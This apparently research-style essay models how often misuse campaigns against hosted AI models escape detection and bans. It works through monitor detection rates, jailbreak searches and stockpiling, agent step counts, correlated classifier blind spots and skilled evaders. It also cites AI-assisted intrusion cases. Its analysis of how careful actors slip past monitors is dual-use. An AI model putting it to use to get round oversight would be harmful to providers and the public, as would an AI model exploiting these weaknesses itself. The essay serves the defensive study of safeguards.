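Greenblatt and Shlegeris's test of about 50 varied requests comes closer to measuring d, because the provider can still catch the red team. They want several teams to try, since one might miss a method that another would find. Each team would include biologists and specialists in language models. The teams wouldn't necessarily know the unpublished details of the safeguards, but they could practise on a mock-up built from downloadable models or on other companies' services.

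To measure the whole chain, the provider would also have to hide from its reviewers which accounts belong to testers. A reviewer who expects a test will read more carefully than usual, which inflates r. Each test campaign should end when the account closes, and the provider should record how many requests the tester made before then and how many yielded useful answers.

To estimate d, the chance that one attempt is caught, divide the number of catches by the total number of attempts. Suppose 20 test campaigns send 380 requests in total, and the provider catches 18 of the campaigns before they reach 50 requests. Then d is about 18/380, or 4.7%. The same records give the value of a, which is also in the survival formula.

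An easier approach is to measure the parts of the chain separately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends a similar approach for safeguards in general, because testing everything at once is often impractical. A provider could estimate f from thousands of red-team requests with bans switched off, then slip some of the flagged conversations into the normal review queue to estimate r. However, the requests a monitor barely flags may also be the ones reviewers clear. Multiplying the two averages would then overestimate d for the actors who matter most.

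### How many trials are enough

Suppose a provider runs n independent test campaigns and catches every one. If the true survival probability is S, this happens with probability (1 − S)^n. The 95% upper bound on S is the value that makes this probability 5%:

S = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Test campaigns, all caught | 95% upper bound on S |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
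| 500 | 0.6% |

A handful of successful tests is therefore weak evidence. To confirm the 0.59% from the 100-request example, a provider would have to run about 500 campaigns of that length and detect every one.

At a d of 5%, 300 campaigns capped at 50 requests each would need only about 5,500 requests in total, less than 2% of the chats in Anthropic's demo. The hard part is finding 300 separate efforts that differ in the ways real campaigns would. If three teams run a hundred campaigns each with the same three methods, the result is closer to three trials than to 300.

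A provider that trusts the survival formula can claim more from fewer trials. Suppose it catches 30 out of 30 campaigns within 50 requests, which puts an upper bound of 9.5% on survival to that length. If d is the same for every attempt and every actor, surviving 100 requests means surviving 50 twice, so the bound falls to 0.9%. But suppose one actor in twenty has a method the monitors can't detect. About 21% of the time, a sample of 30 campaigns would include no such actor, and the provider would then report a bound of 0.9% when at least 5% of campaigns survive.

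Undetected attempts put an upper bound on d in the same way. If a red team sends 50 requests and none is detected, d could still be as high as 5.8%. It takes about 300 undetected attempts to show that d is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

### Methods that attackers may be saving

All these measurements depend on which methods testers and real actors choose to use. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that the strongest jailbreaks may be missing from the evidence. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the provider to discover and fix, while waiting lets the attacker use it on a more capable model. Safeguards might therefore look stronger today than they will when someone uses the best methods.

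The essay's model assumes that a saved jailbreak has a half-life of h months and that its value grows by one unit each time model capabilities double, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ), and the best wait is h/0.693 − τ months, or zero if that is negative. The essay uses 4.3 months as an example value of τ, based on the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. With that value, the model's best wait is about 13 months for a jailbreak with a half-life of a year and zero for one with a half-life under three months.

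Bounty hunters may also have reasons to withhold the jailbreaks they find. In May 2025 Anthropic's bounty programme paid at most $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which the company calculated as $520 an hour if it took 50 hours to find. The company planned to watch black markets for signs that universal jailbreaks were worth more than it paid.

The argument assumes that attackers are strategic and that providers fix the weaknesses they discover. The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as others stockpile software exploits, but gives no observed case. But many attackers have little reason to wait. A criminal who can make money with today's model would lose months of income by waiting, and a group stuck on a laboratory problem needs the answer now.

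## How many attempts a campaign needs

The number of useful answers a campaign needs, N, is the exponent in the survival formula, so the case for relying on bans depends on how accurate the estimate of N is. A provider can raise the detection chance by training better monitors or hiring more reviewers, but it has much less control over N, which depends on the project, the skill of the people behind it and the quality of the model. A provider may also unintentionally lower N by improving its model.

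### Estimates for biological weapons

In their plan for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Shlegeris assume that a catastrophic biological weapon takes at least hundreds of queries, and possibly thousands. They imagine a small team without top experts. Without a model's help, the team would get stuck during manufacture, perhaps as Aum Shinrikyo did, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. The model would help by giving many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give. Greenblatt and Shlegeris doubt that five minutes of advice would be enough, because they don't see how a model could usefully answer such a broad question in one reply. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, says he has no expertise in biosecurity.

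A campaign is far less likely to survive if it needs hundreds of answers than if it needs the dozens that Anthropic's ASL-3 report assumes. If each answer carries a 5% chance of detection, a campaign that needs 50 answers has a 7.7% chance of surviving, while one that needs 300 has a chance of about two in ten million.

Both figures are judgements. The best source for an actual count of how often novices consult a model is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that model the steps of making a virus, using harmless materials. About half had only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models of the time, with safety classifiers off, and sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Participants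 attended about 37 sessions on average, which implies roughly 850 prompts for each person with model access.

The trial fits "hundreds" better than "dozens", but it counts prompts sent, mostly by people who failed. Only 4 of the 77 participants with model access completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. Heavier use of the models also didn't predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for Hong and colleagues to check. Better models could therefore raise the risk by answering in ten prompts what now takes thirty, and by enabling people to finish who would previously have failed however many questions they asked. The survival formula captures the drop in N but not the growth in the number of people who could finish.

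The figure of 850 also overstates how many chances a provider would get to catch a real actor. Growing cells and measuring small volumes of liquid are ordinary laboratory skills, and a question about them looks much the same whoever asks it. The exponent should count only the prompts that a monitor could distinguish from legitimate work. If each recognisable prompt carries a 5% chance of detection, a campaign of 850 prompts survives 1.3% of the time when one prompt in ten is recognisable, and 42% of the time when one in fifty is. An actor can also learn these skills elsewhere. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

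Clymer and colleagues count fulfilled requests, which are harmful questions that the model has answered properly. In their example, experts judge that a novice would benefit from at most three of these a day. This is compatible with 23 prompts a day, since one question can take several prompts and many prompts are routine. At three a day, 37 days of work would yield 111 answers, close to the 100 in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's example.

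When N is uncertain, the low estimates account for most of the risk. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of needing 100 answers and a 10% chance of needing only ten. If each answer carries a 5% chance of detection, the campaign's survival probability is 0.9 × 0.59% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 6.5%. A provider that put the average N of 91 into the formula would get 0.94% and understate the risk by a factor of about seven.

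The formula also treats all N answers as equally hard to get. Clymer and colleagues let their red team begin with the easiest requests, but a real project may depend on one particular answer. Suppose attempts succeed half the time for 99 of the answers and one time in a thousand for the last, and every attempt carries a 0.1% chance of a ban. The actor has an 82% chance of getting the 99 easy answers before being banned, and then only a 50% chance of getting the last one. A provider could therefore gain a lot by concentrating its refusals on a few steps that every route to a weapon requires.

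### Harm with a threshold and harm that accumulates

Harm of this kind has a threshold, so a campaign succeeds only if it collects all N answers it needs. A team that needs 100 answers to build a weapon can't build it with 60. The quantity to minimise is therefore the survival probability, S.

Most cybercrime has no such threshold. Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue that a model that isn't vastly better than the people who already hack for pay does harm mainly by making their labour cheaper, so each answer adds a little damage. Their limit of 100,000 queries for $100 million in damage implies an average of about $1,000 per query. At that rate, an actor with a 5% chance of detection per query does about $19,000 of damage on average before a ban. If the chance is 0.1%, the damage rises to about $1 million. The criminal succeeds if the campaign earns more than the effort and accounts cost, while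 the provider's goal is to keep total damage below some limit.

If a provider doubles its chance of detecting each attempt from 5% to 10%, the survival probability of a campaign that needs 100 answers falls by a factor of more than 200. But the average number of answers a cybercriminal gets before being detected only about halves, from 19 to 9.

Harm can grow with volume. Hackers used Claude to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords, access keys and other secrets (Paganini, 2026, *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps*). A ban halfway through such a search leaves the hackers with whatever they have already found. The case comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, which covers seven areas of harm. Harm from scams, surveillance, influence operations and illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers without permission) mostly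 accumulates in the same way. Projects to build biological or conventional weapons are closer to having a threshold.

Some campaigns combine the two. Check Point Research, part of a cybersecurity company, reports that a single operator used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Breaking into one agency has a threshold, because a half-finished intrusion may yield nothing. But the operator sent 1,088 prompts in all, an average of about 121 per agency, so a ban after the first 500 might still have left several agencies compromised.

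Biology doesn't have a perfectly sharp threshold either. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, a larger share of the group with models got through 21 of the 22 tracked steps, even though that group was no more likely to finish. A banned team keeps what it has learned. If it has 60 of its 100 answers and gets back in, it needs only 40 more, and with a 5% chance of detection per attempt, it has a 13% chance of getting them all.

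### If a few answers are enough

The first commenter on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, who worried that a handful of answers might be enough, supported the plan for the near term but doubted that it would last. The commenter wrote that AI already seemed better than human experts at predicting how proteins fold, and that drug-discovery systems might soon be better at finding toxic substances. The commenter also expected stronger opponents, because a government gains little by breaking the safeguards on a model that only matches the experts it can hire, but a superhuman model would be worth the effort.

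A campaign is harder to catch when it needs fewer answers, and harder still when the actor is skilled. A campaign that needs five answers survives 77% of the time if each answer carries a 5% chance of detection, and 95% of the time if the actor is skilled enough to cut that chance to 1%.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris's own range of 1 to 30 queries comes from a footnote about exceptionally good answers, such as a good high-level idea or a pointer to exactly the right online source. They acknowledged that the disagreement might depend on whether such answers help much with bioterrorism.

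| N | Where the number comes from | Survival at d = 5% | Detection chance that holds survival to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The commenter's "handful" | 77% | 60% |
| 30 | Top of the range in the footnote | 21% | 14% |
| 50 | Anthropic's "dozens" | 7.7% | 8.8% |
| 100 | Greenblatt and Shlegeris's worked example | 0.59% | 4.5% |
| 850 | Prompts per person in the trial by Hong and colleagues | Effectively zero | 0.54% |

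Greenblatt replied that the commenter's worry seemed right, but that models might not become that capable until AI had already transformed the world, for example by making all human labour obsolete. Greenblatt's main exception was a specialised system that designs drugs, viruses or proteins and does most of the work itself. Greenblatt hoped such a system would have few enough uses for a person to screen every request, but still found this scary. For a campaign that needs only five answers, screening every request may be the only option, because few monitors could catch 60% of a careful actor's attempts. Screening would also lower the chance of a useful answer if the system held each answer until a reviewer approved it.

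The trial is some evidence against the objection, at least for the models of mid-2025. Those models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, yet hundreds of prompts to them didn't significantly raise the share of novices who finished. However, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved since. The trial also included only novices. A trained biologist who is missing one idea might need five answers where a novice needs five hundred, so campaigns using the same model can vary widely in length.

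Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument for safeguards is hard to justify where a few requests can do great harm. They treat the project's speed as a separate factor. A provider that takes a month to repair its safeguards can cope with a project that takes several months, but not with one that takes a few days. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. A dangerous process that takes weeks and needs visible materials leaves time to intervene, while one a small group could complete quickly with ordinary resources would call for much harsher measures. The essay's author thinks the quick kind is very unlikely in the near term, because physical bottlenecks still seem important.

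A low N therefore reduces the value of bans more than the value of detection. If an actor gets all five answers on Monday and a reviewer reads them on Thursday, the campaign has survived and closing the account achieves little. But if the actor still has months of laboratory work to do, a report to the police could stop the project.

### Finding a way past the safeguards and using it

Many campaigns have two phases. The actor first searches for a method that gets past the safeguards, then uses it to collect answers. If the search takes m attempts, each with a detection chance of s, and each attempt in the use phase has a detection chance of u, then

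S = (1 − s)^m × (1 − u)^N

A universal jailbreak can bring u close to zero, because a classifier doesn't flag a request it fails to recognise as harmful. The second factor then stays close to 1 even when N is in the hundreds, so needing many answers adds little to the actor's risk of detection. In that case, the provider has to catch the actor during the search for a jailbreak.

A search can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes a late-2025 test in which the institute needed about 660,000 queries to defeat one deployed classifier and about 800,000 to defeat another, using accounts exempt from bans. The institute notes that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on ordinary accounts. If each query had just a 1 in 143,000 chance of detection, a campaign of 660,000 queries would have a 1% chance of going undetected.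 The institute concludes that providers should monitor traffic in bulk for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, because a defence that examines one exchange at a time will struggle against this kind of search.

People can search with far fewer attempts. The four winners of Anthropic's public demo needed an estimated 4,000 chats each. To limit such a search's chance of survival to 1%, the provider would need a detection chance of about 0.12% per chat, more than 150 times as high.

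If the actor searches on another company's service or gets a method from someone else, the provider can catch them only in the use phase. The slow pace of laboratory work then helps the defender. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that retrains its models every 24 hours on newly identified jailbreaks, and they note that a novice who can use only a few answers a day might not get many before the method stops working. Suppose a method lasts ten days and each search for one has a 50% chance of getting the actor banned. Collecting 100 answers at three a day takes 34 days and four methods, so the campaign has about a 6% chance of surviving. An actor who could use all 100 answers in one afternoon would need only one method and have a 50% chance. But developers can patch only the methods they know about, and a private one that never triggers a flag could last much longer than ten days.

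A provider can also catch earlier uses of a jailbreak after learning about it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest a system that reads jailbreaking forums, tests the latest jailbreaks and uses them to retrain the monitors. They add that the provider might check recent queries that resemble a reported jailbreak. If the provider stores traffic for 30 days, as Anthropic now does for its most capable models, this check could find the last 90 answers of an actor who collects three a day. The chance of detection in the use phase would then depend partly on whether anyone else discovers and reports the jailbreak.

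### What counts as one attempt for an agent

An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. One instruction from a person can set off thousands of steps, so the length of a campaign depends on whether we count instructions or steps.

The best public record from 2026 is the Mexican case, in which researchers recovered the operator's files from attacker-controlled servers. Check Point Research reports 34 sessions, 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands that the AI executed. With an independent 0.1% chance of detection each time, the campaign's probability of going undetected is about 97% if the chance applies to each session, 34% if it applies to each prompt and 0.5% if it applies to each command.

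| Unit | Number in the campaign | Survival if each unit has a 0.1% detection chance | Detection chance per unit that holds survival to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 34 | 97% | 13% |
| Prompt | 1,088 | 34% | 0.42% |
| Command | 5,317 | 0.49% | 0.087% |

For a hosted model, the natural unit for counting attempts is a request that reaches the provider, whether a person or a program sends it. An agent's commands may run on the user's computer, but the model that generates them runs on the provider's. After each command, the agent software typically sends the result back to the model to get the next step. The provider can inspect each of these exchanges, including the many that the human operator never reads.

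Fewer prompts therefore don't have to mean fewer chances of detection. If an instruction leads to k steps and each step has a detection chance of c, the detection chance for the whole instruction is

d = 1 − (1 − c)^k

If an instruction sets off 1,000 steps, the actor has a 63% chance of being caught when c, the chance of detection at each step, is 0.1%, and a 9.5% chance when c is 0.01%. A provider that checked only the instruction would lose nearly all of its chance of catching the actor.

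Monitoring every step could be expensive, but a provider can check a sample. For cybercrime, Greenblatt and Shlegeris propose running cheap monitors on all inputs and more expensive ones on a random selection, plus any inputs the cheap monitors flag. Suppose a provider checks one step in fifty, its monitor detects one in twenty of the harmful steps it checks, and every detection leads to a ban. Then c is 0.1%, and a campaign of 5,317 steps has about a 1 in 200 chance of surviving.

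That calculation probably overstates the defender's chance of detecting the campaign. Many of an agent's steps, such as listing the files in a folder, look harmless alone, and the operator's instruction may reveal the purpose far more clearly than any later command. Steps in the same task also resemble one another, so a monitor that misses the first may miss the next hundred, and the 5,317 commands give the provider fewer than 5,317 independent chances to detect misuse.

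Future campaigns may take fewer prompts. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. A stronger agent might do the same work with fewer instructions and fewer mistakes, which would reduce the number of both prompts and steps.

A model can also write a program that does the rest of the work without it. If the hackers in Paganini's account had Claude write a script to search the Android apps, the provider would have seen the requests that produced the script, but not 1.8 million searches. Once the script works, the hackers can keep running it even after the provider closes their account.

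## Why attempts are not independent and attackers are not alike

The survival formula treats all actors as equally hard to catch, all attempts as independent and d as constant throughout a campaign. Real campaigns probably break all three assumptions, mostly in the actor's favour.

### Unequal actors

Suppose half of attackers are clumsy and have a 10% chance of getting caught on each attempt, while the other half have a method that no monitor detects. The average d is 5%, so the formula gives a campaign of 100 attempts a 0.59% chance of survival. But the second group is never caught, so the true chance is about 50%.

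The error always runs in this direction. Plotted against d, (1 − d)^N is a curve that bends upwards whenever N is greater than 1. Jensen's inequality is the rule that the average height of such a curve is never below its height at the average. So

average S ≥ (1 − average d)^N

and the two sides are equal only if every actor has the same d.

The gap can be large even if nobody is undetectable. Suppose d varies between actors according to a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 1 and 19. The average is still 5%, but half the actors face less than 3.6% and about one in six faces less than 1%. Averaging (1 − d)^N over this distribution gives

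average S = 19 / (19 + N)

The mixed group's chance of surviving 100 attempts is 19/119, or about 16%, which is 27 times the figure for identical actors. Survival falls to 1% after 90 attempts for identical actors and after 1,881 for the mixed group.

Or suppose a tenth of actors are skilled and face a d of 0.1%, while the rest face about 5.5%, so the average is again 5%. About 9.3% of campaigns then survive, and the skilled tenth run nearly all of them. If the provider doubled d for everyone else, the average would rise to about 10%, but survival would fall only to 9.0%. Raising d for the skilled tenth from 0.1% to 1% instead would barely change the average but cut survival to 4.0%. A provider that judges its monitors by their average detection rate could easily choose the less effective improvement.

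The limit of three open FBI investigations that Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest is also less effective when some actors are skilled. If one actor in ten is skilled, the chance that some campaign succeeds before the fourth catch is about 32%, compared with 2.3% if all actors are identical.

Contest results suggest that skill at defeating safeguards is very uneven. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes a contest with 11 challenges, in which about a third of the players solved everything and many solved very little. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results of a larger public competition. These contests make a skilled minority of attackers plausible, but they don't show what d its members would face, because contestants don't risk a ban and someone who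 is good at breaking safeguards may still be careless about getting noticed.

For long campaigns, the number of actors with a d close to zero matters far more than the average d. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the same mathematics in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* for a model that gets many tries at each of a set of tasks. On any one task, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially. Averaged over all the tasks, it can shrink much more slowly, as a power of the number of tries, because a few tasks have extremely low success rates. They found this pattern in 128 mathematics problems and in repeated attempts to jailbreak models with 159 harmful prompts. One small model was an exception because every prompt eventually worked on it, so there were no very low success rates to slow the average decline. In a misuse campaign, catching an actor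 corresponds to solving a task, so skilled actors correspond to the tasks that are rarely solved. In the Beta example, doubling the length of a long campaign only about halves its chance of survival, whereas for identical actors it squares that chance.

### Why the remaining actors are harder to catch

The hazard is the chance of getting caught on the next attempt, given that the provider has caught none of the earlier ones. If some actors are easier to catch than others, the average hazard among those still active falls as campaigns go on, even if no individual's hazard changes, because the provider tends to catch the easier ones first.

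Medical statisticians call the unmeasured differences behind this effect frailty. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) illustrates it with an imaginary trial in which half the patients carry an unknown genetic risk. Carriers die at a constant rate of 0.5 per unit of time and the others at 0.1, so the group starts with a rate of 0.3. By time 5, only 12% of the survivors are carriers, and the group's rate has fallen to about 0.15. The group's hazard is the death rate among the survivors, so it falls as carriers die, even though no patient's own risk has changed.

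The two examples with unequal actors behave in the same way:

| Attempts already survived | Hazard, identical actors | Hazard, Beta distribution | Hazard, one skilled actor in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| 50 | 5% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.83% | 0.27% |

A falling hazard like this need not mean that actors are learning to avoid the provider's monitors. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) warn against this kind of inference in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*. Released prisoners become less likely to reoffend as time passes, but this could be because they include one group that has reformed and another that never will, each with a constant risk. Giving actors less feedback could help if they are learning. If the hazard is falling only because the clumsy actors have gone, less feedback won't help, and the provider needs a monitor that detects what the skilled ones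 do.

Frailty also distorts comparisons between monitors. In an imaginary trial by Bartlett and colleagues, a treatment halves every patient's death rate. By time 5, the treated group's rate is only about 30% lower than the untreated group's, because the treatment has kept more of the high-risk patients alive. If a provider tried a better monitor on half its accounts, that monitor would remove the clumsy actors sooner and then seem to lose its advantage. Bartlett and colleagues suggest comparing the share of each group that survives to a chosen time. For a provider, this could be the share of test campaigns that reach 50 requests. They also note that they exaggerated their example, and that the effect is small when the event is rare or people differ only modestly. Neither exception is likely to apply here, because a provider hopes to catch nearly everyone and the skilled may be many times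 harder to catch than the rest.

Estimating d by dividing catches by attempts in test campaigns fails for the same reason. In the Beta example, campaigns capped at 50 requests would give an estimate of about 2.9%, because the testers hardest to catch send a large share of the requests. The survival formula would then predict that 5% of campaigns reach 100 answers, but the true figure is 16%. Clymer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by combining their red-team members' separate results into a distribution.

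### Attempts that resemble one another

Attempts within a single campaign are also related. If a monitor misses one phrasing of a question, it will probably miss a similar phrasing, and an actor who has found wording that works has good reason to keep using it. Suppose 100 attempts fall into ten groups of ten, and the monitor either catches the first attempt in a group or misses the whole group. The provider then has only ten chances to catch the actor, even though it inspects 100 requests. With a 5% chance of detection per group, the campaign survives 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the time.

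Partial dependence can do as much damage. Let ρ be the correlation between the monitor's results on two successive attempts, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always match. Once the monitor has missed an attempt, its chance of catching the next one is d(1 − ρ). With d = 5% and ρ = 0.9, that chance is only 0.5%. If each result depends only on the one before it, 58% of campaigns reach 100 answers. A universal jailbreak is the extreme case, in which evading the monitor once means evading it on nearly every later request.

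Published tests support the idea that misses cluster. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it processes a request and writes the answer. They replayed an automated attacker's recorded successes and counted those the classifier would have missed. The share of all attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the remaining misses were all in 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. No attempt at the other 72 would have succeeded without a flag, while about 3% of attempts at those 16 would have, assuming the attacker spread its attempts evenly across behaviours. An actor whose project falls where the classifier is weak would therefore succeed undetected much more often than the average suggests. The attacker had received no feedback from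 the classifier, so the test measured how well the classifier intercepts attacks that were not designed to evade it.

Whether an attack succeeds can depend more on what it requests than on which safeguard it faces. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on two small, older models. On the main model, the harmful behaviour requested accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attack succeeded. An actor, or anyone testing the monitor, therefore learns much less from asking for the same thing in a hundred ways than from asking for a hundred different things.

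The 70% chance that at least one of 200 campaigns succeeds also assumes that the campaigns are independent. If they all rely on the same method, they may succeed or fail together. The expected number of successes would still be about 1.2, but that average would reflect a small chance of many successes.

### Varied monitors and shared blind spots

A provider can make attempts more independent by varying which monitor checks each request. Suppose an actor's method always defeats nine of a provider's ten monitors and never defeats the tenth. If the provider picks one monitor at random and uses it for the whole campaign, the actor has a 90% chance of finishing undetected. If it picks again for every request, the actor's chance of finishing a campaign of 100 requests undetected falls to about 1 in 38,000. Both schemes run one monitor per request and catch 10% of attempts on average, but picking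 again exposes the actor to a new risk of detection with each request.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris propose this kind of random selection as a way to save money. They would vary the monitors by building them on different models, training them on different data, and letting some read only the request and others only the answer. A monitor could also receive a randomly paraphrased or incomplete copy of the text, which would make it harder for attackers to find wording that reliably gets past it. However, a monitor with less information is worse at detecting misuse.

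Random review by experts has a similar advantage, because actors can't change which requests the provider selects by rewording them. It sets a minimum d for every actor. In the example with one skilled actor in ten, suppose experts also read a random 1% of requests and recognise all the misuse they see. The share of campaigns that survive falls from 9.3% to 3.4%. Reading a random 0.1%, the whole review budget in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's example, would only reduce it to 8.5%. Reading a few requests from every user could be a better use of the experts' time. If half of a campaign's requests reveal its purpose, three chosen at random will include at least one of those about seven times in eight. This assumes that the review happens early enough to matter and that the actor hasn't found a disguise that also fools the experts.

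Adding a second monitor helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two monitors miss harmful requests with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss a given request with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two monitors each miss 95% of requests, both miss 90.3% when they are independent and 93.1% when ρ is 0.6. The combined d is then 9.8% or 6.9%, so even a closely related second monitor is useful against an average actor. The greater danger is that both monitors fail against the same people. In the example with one skilled actor in ten, a second monitor that independently caught 5% of everyone's attempts would cut survival from 9.3% to 0.06%. A monitor that caught 5.6% of ordinary actors' attempts and none of the skilled actors' would also catch 5% on average, but would only cut survival to 9.0%.

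It is uncertain how much the blind spots of real monitors overlap. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, one safeguard blocked nearly everything, and correlations between pairs of the other six ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, so some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, which could explain most of the overlap. These figures can't be used directly in the formula because the attacker prepared different requests for each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that a safeguard's strength depends on the attack. The strongest safeguard let through 3% of attempts under one attack and 19% under another that used a thirtieth of the search effort.

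Building monitors on different language models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors are correlated, more strongly when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), using different families of models lowers the correlation but leaves a shared blind spot. None of these studies is about people trying to evade a monitor, but a provider that builds its monitors on the two best models should expect some of their mistakes to overlap.

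Using different kinds of evidence seems more promising. In a test at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers that read text with a probe, a classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it protects and needs very little compute. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-team tests, the scores of the probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and it used less compute. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* reports that the errors of probes on different models are at least as correlated as the errors in the models' written answers. The two findings are compatible because the benefit in Anthropic's test came from pairing a probe with a text classifier.

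### Hazards that change with experience

So far each actor's own d has stayed fixed. If the hazard on attempt i is hᵢ, the survival probability is the product of the separate chances of getting through:

S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_N)

The provider's chance of eventually catching an actor who never stops depends on the sum of the hazards. Each factor 1 − h is at most e^(−h), so S is at most e^(−H), where H is the sum of the hazards so far. If H grows without limit, S falls to zero and detection is certain in the end. If H stays bounded and no single hazard equals 1, the actor has some chance of never getting caught, because the hazards after some point must add up to less than 1 and the chance of detection from then on can't exceed their sum.

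Suppose an actor starts with a hazard of 5% and learns enough from each attempt to reduce it by a tenth. The hazards are then 5%, 4.5%, 4.05% and so on. Because they add up to only 0.5, the actor has about a 60% chance of surviving forever, and nearly all the risk comes in the first few dozen attempts. Slower learning helps much less. If the hazard falls by only 1% of its value each time, 4% of campaigns survive 100 attempts, compared with 0.59% if it stays at 5%.

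Detection that is certain eventually can also come too late to offer much protection. If the hazard on attempt n is 5% divided by n, the hazards add up without limit, so the actor is certain to be detected if the attempts continue forever. But the actor has a 77% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 49% chance of surviving a million.

Little direct evidence exists on how fast actors learn. In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the overall success rate hardly changed as attempts accumulated. Individual participants may still have improved, since those who joined late or tried a new model would have lowered the average. Contestants also had no reason to practise avoiding detection, which is different from succeeding at an attack.

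The provider can learn during a campaign too. A request that looks innocent alone may look suspicious after fifty related ones. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this on simulated tasks in which a user splits a harmful goal into a median of seven harmless-looking requests. A monitor that saw only the AI agent's current message flagged 78.4% of the harmful conversations, while one that read the whole conversation and judged the purpose of the requests together flagged 95.6%. Most of the gain came from the history, because a third monitor that read everything but judged only the current action flagged 94.3%. Each monitor was allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. Pramod and colleagues caution that their results don't show how the monitors would perform against someone deliberately trying to evade them.

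The hazard rises as evidence builds up. Suppose it is 0.1% on the first attempt and increases by 0.1 percentage points with each further attempt. A campaign of 100 attempts then survives 0.54% of the time, about as often as with a constant 5% hazard, although the monitor detects almost nothing at first. But a campaign of ten attempts survives 95% of the time, compared with 60% at a constant 5%. Accumulated evidence therefore helps against long campaigns, provided the actor doesn't spread the attempts over accounts that the provider can't connect.

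Changing the monitors can undo what an actor has learned. For the actor whose hazard falls by a tenth with each attempt, updates that return the hazard to 5% after every 20 attempts cut the chance of surviving 100 attempts from 60% to 11%. Updates after every ten attempts cut it to 3.6%. Retraining the monitors therefore helps most against slow campaigns, which make fewer attempts between updates, and it helps only if it defeats the method in use.

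Anthropic's classifiers show this kind of adaptation over a longer period. After testers found attacks that its separate input and output classifiers missed, the company replaced those classifiers with a single one that reads the request and the answer together. According to Cunningham and colleagues, testers then found high-risk vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt. They found only two, though, so the drop could be due to chance.

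## From flag to ban: false alarms, repeated flags and review delays

A provider could catch more campaigns by closing an account whenever a monitor flags a request, but it would also ban many innocent customers, because their chance of a false flag grows with each request. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one flag in n harmless requests is 1 − 0.999^n. This is 9.5% for a user who sends 100 requests and 63% for one who sends 1,000.

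Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds of their cybersecurity probe by the share of whole sessions it flags, because one false flag can interrupt a harmless session. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% at its more sensitive setting and 0.09% at its stricter one. If flags are independent, a programmer who runs 100 harmless sessions has a 43% chance of at least one false flag at the more sensitive setting and an 8.6% chance at the stricter one.

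False alarms are also more common for some kinds of user than for others. At the more sensitive setting, the same probe flagged 5.7% of 750 harmless cybersecurity requests from a test of whether models refuse such questions needlessly. A security specialist who sent 100 requests like these would almost certainly get a flag. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes a defence against people who copy a model by querying it, tests heavy users separately for this reason. None of its simulated profiles set off a false alarm, but the most demanding one, rapid exam revision, came close, with a 95th-percentile suspicion score of 0.57 against an alarm threshold of 0.6.

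### Waiting for more than one flag

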